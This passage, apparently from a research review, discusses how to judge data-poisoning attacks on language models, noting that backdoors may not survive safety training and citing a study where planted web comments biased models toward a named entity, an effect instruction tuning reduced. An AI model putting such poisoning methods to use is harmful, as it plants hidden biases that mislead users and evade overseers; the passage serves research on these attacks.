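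A measure of stealth also means little without a measure of the attack's effect on the trained model, since an attack that changes nothing is perfectly stealthy. That effect may shrink in later stages of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted web comments made models prefer one named entity over another. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, left about 40% of this effect in a 65-million-parameter model and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.
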